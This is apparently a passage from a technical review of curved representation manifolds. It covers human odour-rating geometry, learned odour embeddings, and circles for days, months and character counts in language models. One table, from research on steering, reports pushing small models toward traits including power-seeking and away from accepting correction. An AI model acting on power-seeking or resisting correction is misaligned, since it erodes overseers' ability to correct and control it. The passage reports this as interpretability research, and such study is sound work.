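Another theory starts from the concept instead of the text. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept, which they call a feature, as a set of values with distances between them, such as the hues on a colour wheel. They make two assumptions. First, each value has its own vector of length 1, and small changes in a value produce small changes in its vector. The vectors together then have the same basic form as the concept, so a cycle becomes a loop and an interval becomes an open curve. Second, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

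Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c have a squared distance of 2 − 2c. For nearby values, c is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the negative slope of g at zero. The distance between the vectors is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Adding up many small steps gives the main theorem:

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

For example, if g′(0) is −0.005 for years, a decade has length 1 along the curve. Distances along the curve are therefore meaningful even when it bends in complicated ways.

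Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colours in an OpenAI text embedding model and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. For dates, distances along the loop correlated with calendar distances at 0.97, while the evidence for colours was weaker. The years were in almost perfect order along their curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they were not evenly spaced. A scale based on log(2019 − year) fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99 between distances. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. The researchers chose 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year, but they adopted the logarithmic scale only after equal spacing had failed, so it needs testing on other models.

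An exactly exponential decline in similarity conflicts with the smoothness this theorem requires. Under such a decline, the distance between neighbouring vectors is proportional to the square root of d, not to d. Placing twice as many items on the same timeline then makes the path about 1.4 times as long, and its length grows without limit as the spacing shrinks. This path looks jagged at every scale and has no tangent, so it is not a smooth manifold. The plotted curve looks smooth even if the full path is jagged, because words do not come in arbitrarily fine steps and the first few components keep only the slow waves. Modell and colleagues had to drop all but the first few components of the text embeddings to make the distances match.

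### Curvature from scaling vectors to the same length

Scaling vectors to length 1, as Koulakov and colleagues did with the odour profiles, can bend a straight line by itself. Take five profiles that run from purely "fruity" to purely "burnt":

| Usage (%) | After scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|
| (100, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| (75, 25) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| (50, 50) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (25, 75) | (0.32, 0.95) |
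| (0, 100) | (0.00, 1.00) |

Scaling moves the points from a straight line onto a quarter of a circle, so the best straight line accounts for 95% of the variance instead of 100%. Scaling also makes distances saturate. Profiles have no negative entries, so two profiles of length 1 can be at most √2 apart, and they reach this distance as soon as they share no descriptors.

The other definitions of length that the researchers tried also force the profiles onto a curved or bent surface. Dividing each profile by the sum of its entries would be a more informative comparison, because it also removes overall intensity but keeps straight lines straight, since all profiles with the same sum lie in a flat subspace. If the fitted surface were then much less curved, the sphere would account for much of the original curvature.

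Transformers also add curvature by rescaling vectors. Before most computations, a normalisation layer divides a token's vector by the typical size of its entries, sometimes after subtracting their mean. Vectors with 4,096 entries then lie on a sphere of radius about 64. The layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. In most current models, the residual stream keeps the unscaled vector, so the added curvature affects the input to the next computation but not the activations that researchers record from the residual stream, unless they rescale those activations too.

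The size of this effect depends on how far a concept turns the vector. If the concept's values span an angle of 90°, the middle of the arc lies away from the straight line between its ends by 21% of that line's length. For 10°, it is only 2%. A single concept may turn a full activation very little, because many other features contribute to it. Modell and colleagues isolated the years with a sparse autoencoder before scaling the vectors to length 1, so the angle can be larger and the bending greater.

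They also suggest why curves might help a network. A linear computation on a straight timeline can only produce a result that rises or falls steadily with the year. It can also produce a result that peaks in the middle years if the timeline is a parabola, and further bends allow more complicated functions.

### Whether pleasantness could explain the odour surface

The C shape in the odour data could be an example of the horseshoe effect. If descriptors change gradually with pleasantness, people would use "putrid" at one end, "fragrant" at the other and words such as "woody" mostly in between. The two ends would share few descriptors, so the distance between profiles would level off as the difference in pleasantness grew, and the profiles would lie along a curve.

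A single gradient can easily produce two of the reported results. The two-dimensional surface accounts for 94% of the variance in the first three components, but a parabola with only one coordinate accounts for 92% in a long random walk. The odorants also gather near the ends of the elevation scale, which closely follows the first component. Evenly spaced items on a horseshoe do the same, because a cosine changes slowly near its highest and lowest values. A third of such items fall in the outer 13% of the first component's range. The crowding therefore does not necessarily mean that smells of middling pleasantness are rare.

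Other results suggest that pleasantness alone does not explain the shape. The first three components hold only 52% of the variance in the odour data, compared with 83% for the random walk, although rating noise and differences unrelated to any gradient would lower the odour figure. The second coordinate is stronger evidence, because it runs from "etherish" and "medicinal" to "burnt" and "woody", which does not look like a contrast between smells of middling pleasantness and smells at either extreme. Most likely, pleasantness produces much of the bend and some other quality gives the strip its width.

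Koulakov and colleagues do not report a test of this explanation. An analyst could use separate pleasantness ratings to estimate how the use of each of the 146 descriptors changes with pleasantness, then generate artificial profiles from these trends and add panel noise. If PCA and the quadratic fit gave the same C shape for the artificial profiles, pleasantness would be enough to explain the bend. The spread of real odorants along the second coordinate at a fixed level of pleasantness would show how much variation along that coordinate pleasantness does not explain.

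### Which features of a curve are informative

Almost any ordered items produce a parabola or ripples if the distances between them level off as they get further apart in the order, so these shapes are weak evidence about any particular subject. A C shape in odour ratings and another in a language model therefore do not indicate that smell and language share a structure. The bulge that comes from scaling vectors to length 1 is even weaker evidence about the items, since the same scaling would bend a straight line.

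The order of points along the curve carries information, since shuffling each column of the table separately would destroy it. Whether the curve is closed or open is also informative, because it distinguishes months from years. Spacing is informative when distances along the curve are reliable, as in GPT-2, where recent decades are more spread out. Departures from the expected waves, such as the misplaced "May" and the kinks at the world wars, give the most specific information. To find such departures in other data, a researcher can calculate the curve that the measured decline in similarity would produce, then look for where the data differ from it.

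## Does human odour geometry reappear in learned embeddings?

Several kinds of neural network represent odorants as points, and researchers have compared the arrangement of these points with human descriptions of smells. How to interpret a match depends on the network's training data. A network trained on human odour labels may just reproduce them, so a match is more surprising in a network trained only on molecular structures. General language models fall in between, because their training text includes many descriptions of smells among other material.

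### Comparing two spaces

Two spaces usually have different numbers of coordinates with unrelated meanings, so researchers compare the distances between odorants rather than individual coordinates. In representational similarity analysis, they calculate the distance between every pair of odorants in each space and correlate the two lists. Ordinary significance tests do not apply to this correlation because each odorant belongs to many pairs. Researchers instead use the Mantel test, which shuffles the odorants in one space many times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the original.

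A held-out linear mapping tests whether positions in one space predict positions in the other. The analyst finds the matrix that best converts one set of coordinates into the other for most of the odorants, applies it to the rest, and correlates the predicted coordinates with the true ones.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction in each space that makes the odorants' positions along the two directions correlate as highly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The sum of the squared correlations is a rough count of the dimensions the two spaces share. For example, three pairs with correlations of 1, 0.7 and 0.1 give a sum of 1.5.

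Two shapes can score high on these measures and still differ. For example, the five points on the parabola y = x² at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 lie on a curve, while five evenly spaced points on a line do not. When the points are paired in order, a linear mapping predicts the positions on the line perfectly from those on the parabola, CCA finds one fully shared dimension, and the two sets of distances correlate at 0.62.

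### Networks that learn from odour labels

The best-known learned odour space is the Principal Odor Map, which Brian Lee and colleagues published in 2023. Taleb, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?*, describe it as a message-passing graph neural network, which treats a molecule as atoms linked by bonds and repeatedly updates each atom's vector using its neighbours' vectors. Lee's team trained it on about 5,000 molecules from the GoodScents and Leffingwell collections, which experts had labelled with 138 odour words. Later studies mostly use OpenPOM, an open copy that represents each molecule by 256 numbers.

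The training data limit what any such network can learn about odour geometry. The labels are yes-or-no and ignore concentration, although furanol smells of strawberry when dilute and of caramel when concentrated (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *GraphNOSE*). The dataset's notation for molecules also leaves out their three-dimensional arrangement, so two mirror-image molecules get the same point even if they smell different. Sharma and colleagues trained a newer network in which all the atoms can exchange information at once. On chemically unusual molecules it scored 84%, compared with 81% for OpenPOM, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. It has the same limitations because it learned from the same labels and notation.

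*DeepNose* describes a network that uses three-dimensional shape instead. The researchers placed each molecule in a small cube in 640 orientations, and the network averaged its results over all of them to produce 96 features. They made one Isomap map of the Leffingwell molecules from the human labels and another from the 96 features, then rotated the second to match the first. The two layouts were similar, but since the network had learned from Leffingwell labels, this mainly shows that the training worked. Mixtures of up to 43 ingredients provided a more independent test. Although the network had learned only from single compounds, distances between the mixtures' features correlated at 0.40 with how different the mixtures smelled to people.

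In *Grounding olfactory perception in language*, Mascart, Koulakov and colleagues compared six odour spaces. One came from DeepNose, one from OpenPOM, and two from sentence-embedding models that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on odour descriptions. The other two were Isomap maps of the GoodScents and Leffingwell labels.

The squared canonical correlations between DeepNose and OpenPOM added up to about 21. A linear mapping from DeepNose to OpenPOM, fitted to 80% of the molecules, predicted the OpenPOM positions of the remaining 20% with a correlation of 0.85. This agreement is notable because one network uses molecular shape and the other uses bonds. However, both were trained on GoodScents and Leffingwell labels, which could explain much of it. The networks may also have been trained on many of the molecules held out from the mapping.

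The figure of 21 also includes some chance agreement. For two unrelated random spaces with p and q coordinates, the expected sum over n molecules is pq/(n − 1). If the comparison used 96 and 256 coordinates and about 5,000 molecules, chance would contribute about 5. The paper's main text gives no value for shuffled molecules. Chance agreement does not inflate the held-out correlation of 0.85 in this way.

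The fine-tuned sentence embeddings predicted positions on the two label maps with correlations of 0.62 to 0.72. Here too, the embeddings and the maps are not independent, because the sentence models had learned from descriptions in the same collections, and annotators had extracted the labels from such descriptions.

In *NOSE*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined molecules, smell receptors and odour descriptions in a single space. To keep similar odours together, they used a language model to find odour words with similar meanings. In training, a molecule's own descriptions counted as full matches and these related words as half matches. They say this turns separate labels into "a continuous odor semantic manifold". Because the training builds in some of this continuity, the finished space is not independent evidence that smells vary continuously.

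Accurate predictions do not show that a model has a particular geometry either, because very different arrangements of the molecules can support almost equally good predictions. On the 138 labels, NOSE scored 0.876, where guessing scores 0.5. Uni-Mol, a general model of molecules that NOSE builds on, scored 0.873, and a simple list of chemical substructures scored 0.850.

### Networks that learn from molecules alone

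MoLFormer is a transformer trained without odour labels to fill in missing pieces of chemical formulas written as text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Taleb and colleagues used its last layer to represent each odorant as a vector of 768 numbers, then compared the similarity between vectors with human judgements of how alike the odours smell. The correlation was 0.64 for 359 pairs judged by 139 people, and 0.66 for 195 pairs judged by 94 people. Part of the human arrangement of smells therefore follows from chemical structure alone.

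MoLFormer's embeddings were much less useful for predicting individual odour qualities. The researchers reduced the embeddings to 20 principal components, fitted a linear model for each descriptor and tested each model on new odorants. The table shows the average correlations between predicted and actual ratings.

| Human ratings | MoLFormer | OpenPOM | 15 chemical properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 molecules, 55 people | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
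| 160 molecules, 3 people | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

For the smaller set, 15 ordinary chemical properties worked better than either network. The gap between the two kinds of result may exist because overall similarity depends heavily on a few broad differences. Pleasantness, for example, correlates with molecular size, so an embedding that reflects size could match many similarity judgements without separating "burnt" from "medicinal".

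Taleb and colleagues also plotted the first two principal components. Floral, meaty and ethereal molecules fell in different regions for MoLFormer, much as they did for OpenPOM. The plots are flat projections, so they cannot show whether either model's points lie on a curved surface like the one in the human ratings.

### Word similarity and odour similarity

Words can be close in a language model for reasons that have nothing to do with smell. *Predicting natural language descriptions of mono-molecular odorants* (Gutiérrez, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2018) compared human odour ratings with fastText word vectors trained on over 16 billion words of general text. "Sweet" was near "sour" in the word space because people use opposites in similar contexts. In the odour ratings, "sweet" was near "bakery" and "sour" near "decayed".

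The two spaces still had much in common. The researchers learned a conversion from the vectors for 19 general odour words to the vectors for 131 more specific Atlas descriptors, then applied it to human ratings on the 19 words. This predicted the ratings of 58 molecules on the 131 descriptors with a median correlation of 0.47, without using any Atlas ratings. The result concerns relations between odour words and does not show that fastText contains information about how any particular molecule smells, since the predictions started from human ratings.

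Sentence embeddings have a similar weakness. Mascart and colleagues used one person's description of a molecule to search for another person's description of it. The second description was among the 20 closest matches in 38% of cases with a general sentence model, and in 64% after fine-tuning on odour descriptions. General models evidently give considerable weight to parts of a sentence that have little to do with smell.

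Su and colleagues found a larger effect with Qwen3 Embedding, a general text model. They wrote 31 queries and chose suitable answers for each. For "lemon" minus "sour", the answers were words like "citrus" and "orange". The original model ranked a suitable answer in its top ten for 3% of the queries, and the fine-tuned version did so for 55%.

In *Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 40 people smelled scents and described them aloud, and a system based on OpenAI text embeddings guessed which of 20 scents they meant. It guessed lemon and peppermint too often and repeatedly missed rosemary. When one person described a green, fresh plant used in stews, the system chose eucalyptus. But the text representing each scent gave its botanical source and registry number, not its smell, so some of the errors may come from this text rather than from how the model represents odours.

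### GPT-4o-mini and the Atlas ratings

Two papers compare a general language model with the Atlas. In *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the names of the odorants in each of the 12,720 pairs of the 160 Atlas samples and asked it to rate their similarity from 0 to 1. The scores correlated at 0.332 with the distances between the human profiles. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, the larger models' scores agreed better with the human data.

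The agreement appeared with cosine distance, which depends only on the proportions in a profile, but largely disappeared with straight-line distance. Koulakov and colleagues' scaling also kept only the proportions, so cosine distance is appropriate for comparisons with their surface.

In a follow-up, *Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions* (Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to describe each odorant in words. They used a separate model to turn the descriptions into vectors, then compared distances with the Atlas again:

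| Source of the distances | Correlation with the Atlas |
|---|---|
| Similarity scores for pairs of names | 0.332 |
| Descriptions from a simple prompt | 0.295 |
| Descriptions from an optimised prompt | 0.345 |

All three correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but even the highest accounts for only 12% of the variation in the distances. The researchers did not estimate how well a second human panel would match the Atlas on this measure, so it is unclear how far the model falls short of people. The vectors also come from running GPT-4o-mini's answers through another model, and the researchers did not examine GPT-4o-mini's own activations.

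Chemical names might also explain some of the agreement. In the published examples, descriptions from the simple prompt often repeat the odorant's name and list its uses in perfume. Those from the optimised prompt leave out the names and match the Atlas slightly better, so repeated names probably do not account for the result. However, GPT-4o-mini still received the name as input, and the ending of a name often reveals the type of chemical, such as "-ol" for many alcohols. Alcohols, carboxylic acids and aromatic compounds each tended to cluster on both the human map and the model's map. Comparing the Atlas with embeddings of the names alone, and then comparing distances only within each chemical class, would show how much of the correlation depends on these clues.

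### The smell of foods in Llama's activations

In *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026) prompted Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for ten adjectives describing the smell of each of about 1,240 foods and drinks. They averaged the model's layer 18 activations over the words of each answer, then used the similarity of two averages to estimate how alike the two items smell, without having anyone smell them.

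The researchers then tried to predict these similarities from lists of the molecules in each food, about 8,500 in all. Their method gives every molecule a vector and represents a food by the average:

z = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

where e₁ to eₙ are the vectors of the food's n molecules. Training adjusts the vectors until the similarities between the averages correlate as highly as possible with the similarities from Llama.

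For foods left out of training, the learned vectors gave a correlation of 0.545, compared with 0.292 for counting shared molecules and 0.368 for counting them with a separate weight for each molecule. The learned vectors did better because two foods can be close even when they contain different molecules, if those molecules have similar vectors. For pairs of foods with no molecules in common, the correlation was still 0.432.

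This success alone does not show that Llama's activations represent smell. Oranges and lemons share many molecules, but they also appear in similar recipes and look alike. Pashakhanloo and Murthy therefore repeated the experiment with prompts about taste, appearance, texture and colour, and with embeddings of the food names alone. Molecules predicted the similarities between the name embeddings about as well as those between the activations for the smell prompts.

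The researchers compared the learned molecule vectors with the GoodScents and Leffingwell labels, which they had not used in training. Vectors learned from smell or taste prompts matched these human labels better than vectors learned from food names or the other prompts. For the 20 molecules whose vectors were most consistent between training runs, the correlation was 0.57, compared with nearly zero for shuffled molecules. Prompts about smell thus seem to bring out information about human odours beyond the identity of the food. Smell and taste are hard to separate, however, because the similarities from the two prompts correlated at 0.81 when the researchers used word embeddings of the adjectives.

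### Two, six, 21 and 141 dimensions

These studies and the earlier work on odour ratings report very different numbers of dimensions, but the numbers do not measure the same thing.

| Number | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Koulakov and colleagues | Coordinates of a curved surface that accounts for 56% of the variance in the Atlas |
| About 6 | Kepple and Koulakov | Coordinates at which an Isomap map stops recovering many more odour labels |
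| About 21 | *Grounding olfactory perception in language* | Sum of squared canonical correlations between DeepNose and OpenPOM |
| About 141 | Pashakhanloo and Murthy | Average length of the molecule vectors that best predicted food similarities |

The two coordinates of the curved surface were the researchers' choice, not an estimate.

The 21 shared dimensions are flat, so they are compatible with a curved surface that has few coordinates. A surface with two coordinates can span 20 flat dimensions if it is described by polynomial terms up to the fifth degree. But 21 independent odour qualities would also give 21 shared dimensions. CCA gives a direction with hardly any variation the same weight as the main axis, so some of the shared dimensions may matter little to the overall arrangement.

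The average vector length over many training runs was 141. In each run, the researchers tried lengths such as 50, 100, 200 and 500 and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of foods. They note that the average is of the same order as the number of human smell receptor types, roughly 350 to 400. This is weak evidence of a connection, since the best length could change with the number of foods or the training method. The average is also an ambient dimension, not an intrinsic one.

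### Fitting the odour surface to embeddings

None of the studies described here fits the 2011 surface to a network's embeddings. They show that similarities between odorants in human judgments partly match those in networks, but not that the odorants lie on the same curved surface in both.

A direct test could start from the 138 distinct molecules in the Atlas. An analyst would fit the quadratic surface to the human profiles, which gives each odorant two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The analyst would then fit the same quadratic formula, with new coefficients, to predict each odorant's embedding from x₁ and x₂. Because the human data already fix the coordinates, this second fit is an ordinary regression.

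The analyst would fit the surface and the regression repeatedly, each time leaving out a different tenth of the odorants. The human ratings of a left-out odorant would determine its position on the surface, and the regression would predict its embedding from that position. Unlike the 2011 jackknife, this would be a real prediction, because the embedding would not be used to choose the position.

Dropping the three second-order terms gives a flat version of the prediction. If the full formula predicts left-out odorants no better than the flat version, the embeddings do not share the bend of the human surface. A second comparison would replace the formula's five terms with the first five principal components of the Atlas profiles. If these predict the embeddings much better, the networks capture information in the ratings that the curved surface leaves out. Shuffling the embeddings among the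 odorants and repeating the whole procedure would show how well the formula performs by chance.

Networks trained on odour labels would need to be retrained without the Atlas molecules, because many of them probably appear in GoodScents or Leffingwell. For language models, embeddings of the chemical names alone would be a further control.

The second coordinate, azimuth, would be the most informative part of the result, because a shared bend along the first coordinate could be a horseshoe effect of pleasantness alone. If the embeddings also followed the change from "medicinal" to "burnt" among odorants of similar pleasantness, they would share more of the human surface than its main axis. With only 138 molecules, this test would have few odorants at each level of pleasantness. The 480 molecules rated by 55 people would allow a larger test, but those ratings cover only 23 descriptors and would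 require a new fit of the human surface.

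## Curves for single concepts in language models, and whether the models use them

Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, probably because of regularities in their training text, but they might not use the circle. Researchers test whether a model's later layers depend on such a curve by changing an activation and observing how this affects the output.

### Fitting a curve and then testing it

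The researcher starts with a fixed prompt, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and varies one concept, here the day. They record the activation at one layer and one token, repeat this with other sentences, and average the activations for each day. A smooth curve through the seven averages is the candidate concept manifold. The test is to edit the activation for a new prompt:

h′ = h − m(old) + m(new)

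Here h is the recorded activation, m(old) is the average for the day in the prompt, and m(new) is the average for a different day or a point on the curve between two days. The rest of the activation, which may carry the grammar and subject of the sentence, does not change. If the model then continues a prompt about Monday as it would one about Thursday, its later layers must use the changed part to determine the day. An edit of equal size in a random direction serves as a control.

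Koulakov and colleagues had no comparable test. They could compare different odorants, but could not raise one odorant's elevation while keeping its azimuth fixed and then ask the panel to describe it again. Their surface describes the ratings, but it remains unknown whether smell perception depends on its two coordinates.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) carried out an early test of this kind in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar directions in sparse autoencoder dictionaries and examined the activations each group could reconstruct. In three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2, days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

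The researchers then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, while Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. Next, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Two coordinates were therefore nearly enough for the later layers to identify the day in the question. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

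GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, close to the 7 or so and 12 or so expected from guessing. So a circle in a model's activations doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it.

A model may answer month questions correctly without rotating around the circle, where six months would be half a turn. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers copied the part of the activation that holds the result from a month question into a plain addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model gave the predicted sum, sometimes with 100 added, and it never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction also worked, with 6 + 8 producing "February".

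Most of this addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching off those neurons reduced the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. A circle for the answer month becomes detectable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum.

The 28 neurons do use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. On the circle of period 10, for example, 14 has the same position as 4. The results of Engels and colleagues still hold, because moving a point on the month circle changes which month the later layers use. But their intervention cannot distinguish rotating the point from converting the month to a number and adding, since both give the same answer.

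### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues give a much fuller account of how a model uses a curve. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

Much of the text that models learn from has a fixed line width. To continue it correctly, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit, although its input contains only token numbers, which don't show how wide the text is. In the researchers' main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and this word would bring the line to 51 characters, so a line break should come first. The word "tin" would fit, since it would bring the line to only 46.

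The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of their variance. Ten features from a sparse dictionary together cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widen as the count increases.

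A linear regression on the activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. The counts could still lie on a curve, because a high R² requires only that the activations rise steadily with the count along one direction, however they bend in others.

### Why the counting curve ripples

A rippled curve in six dimensions is a compromise between storing 150 counts along a straight line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. On a line, if neighbouring counts were far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, the vector for 150 would be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and normalisation would remove most of that difference. Perpendicular directions would keep all the counts distinct but would take 150 dimensions.

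For example, suppose that each extra character turns a point on one circle by 2° and a point on a second circle by 12°. On the first circle, all 150 counts fit into 300°, so no two share a position, but neighbouring counts are only 0.035 radii apart. On the second, neighbouring counts are 0.21 radii apart, but positions repeat every 30 characters. Using both circles, which takes four dimensions, gives every count its own position and makes neighbouring counts easier to distinguish than on the first circle alone.

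The drawback is that some distant counts become similar again. If both circles have the same radius, the cosine similarity of two counts falls to −0.07 at 15 characters apart and rises to 0.75 at 30. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found a fainter version in Claude. They also reproduced it without a language model, by taking vectors around a ring that were similar only to their near neighbours and computing their best five-dimensional approximation. The approximation rippled because, as with the months, the leading components of a regular ring are waves.

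### How attention heads detect the end of the line

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It scores each earlier token by the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current token and one from the earlier token, and gives more weight to tokens with higher scores.

In Claude, the activation at each line break also encodes the width of the line that just ended, on a second curve. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the two curves relative to each other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between directions for counts and widths is at most about 0.25. Afterwards it is close to 1 for the pairs that line up, and the heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

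The slow circle in the example above shows why a curve is useful here. If count i lies at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees, their dot product is cos(2(k − i)), which is highest when the line is full. Rotating the counts forward by 16 degrees changes the dot product to cos(2(k − i) − 16), which is highest when eight characters remain, whether the width is 50 or 120. On a straight line, the dot product would be i × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak at any particular difference.

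One such head is not enough, because the output of one head was similar with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model therefore adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

The interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional counting subspace from an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average for the true count within those six dimensions with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

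The researchers also used the mechanism to mislead the model. Some counting heads attend to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the example without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect, but pairs that drew more attention from these heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

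These findings all concern one model, Claude. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that several families of openly available models also predict line breaks reliably, though even the largest version of GPT-2 predicts them poorly. Information about position in the line usually peaks in these models' middle layers, so the mechanism may differ in detail from Claude's.

### Moving along the curve or straight across it

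Researchers often steer a model towards a concept by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the concept's values lie on a circle, a straight line between two of them passes through the inside of the circle. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart on a circle of radius 1, and their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 from the centre. The midpoint between opposite values is the centre, where no angle is defined. Neighbouring weekdays are about 51° apart and their midpoint is 0.90 from the centre, so over short distances a straight line stays close to the circle.

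A straight line also covers the angles unevenly. Monday and Thursday are about 154° apart. A quarter of the way along the line between them, the angle has changed by only 12°, and at three quarters it has changed by 143°. The angle changes fastest near the middle, where the line passes Tuesday and Wednesday and is closest to the centre.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, observed the same kind of jump in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted curves to layer 28 activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" When they steered along a curve, the model's probabilities moved steadily from one value to the next. When they steered along a straight line, the probabilities jumped between values that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated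 words became more likely than any single value.

To measure this, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far the outputs were from this curve during steering. They defined the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the sets are identical.

| Concept | Total distance, along the curve | Total distance, straight line |
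|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight routes strayed 2.8 times as far as the curved ones. Both begin and end at the same averages, so the whole difference comes from the points in between, and the choice of route doesn't matter if the goal is only to change Monday to Thursday.

The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. For weekdays, the path formed by these activations matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

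*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, gives a general formula for steering along a curve:

v = γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Here γ is the curve, z is the activation's current position along it, α is the distance to move, and v is the vector to add. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, then v = αw for every starting point. On a bent curve, v depends on z, so no single steering vector is correct for every starting point.

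The advantage is less consistent for traits that have no obvious sequence of values. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, used second- and third-degree polynomials, which makes their method a relative of the odour fit. The polynomial runs in the opposite direction, however. Koulakov and colleagues computed each profile from its coordinates, whereas Raval and colleagues compute coordinates from the activation and then have to approximate the way back. These are some of their results for two small models:

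| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (rise in probability, points) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction (rise in probability, points) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour (rise in score out of 100) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness (rise in score out of 100) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |

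Across all eight traits and both models, curved steering did better than straight-line steering in ten comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Straight-line steering barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers, so a weak baseline may explain some of the largest gaps. Raval and colleagues defined each trait by two groups of examples, with and without it, so they could not check whether the curve passes through intermediate values in order.

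### A sheet for two quantities

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case with two continuous quantities, the mean and standard deviation of a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so its activations had to reflect both quantities.

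The activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve when the standard deviation was fixed at 100. Those for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, formed a second curve roughly perpendicular to the first. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 brought the output's mean to 500 but also made the output much more spread out. Steering along the fitted curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

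The wider spread may not be unusual for the model. When the researchers switched the input from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the output's mean adjusted quickly, but the output's spread grew at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A path that leaves the curve for a fixed standard deviation may therefore stay on or near the larger sheet formed by all combinations of mean and standard deviation.

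That sheet cannot be worked out from the two curves alone. Sarfati and colleagues tried the simplest rule:

c(μ, σ) ≈ c₀ + [c(μ, 100) − c₀] + [c(500, σ) − c₀]

Here c is the average activation for mean μ and standard deviation σ, and c₀ is the average activation where the curves cross, at μ = 500 and σ = 100. The rule adds the separate effects of changing the mean and the standard deviation. Its predictions clearly differed from the measured averages for other combinations of μ and σ.

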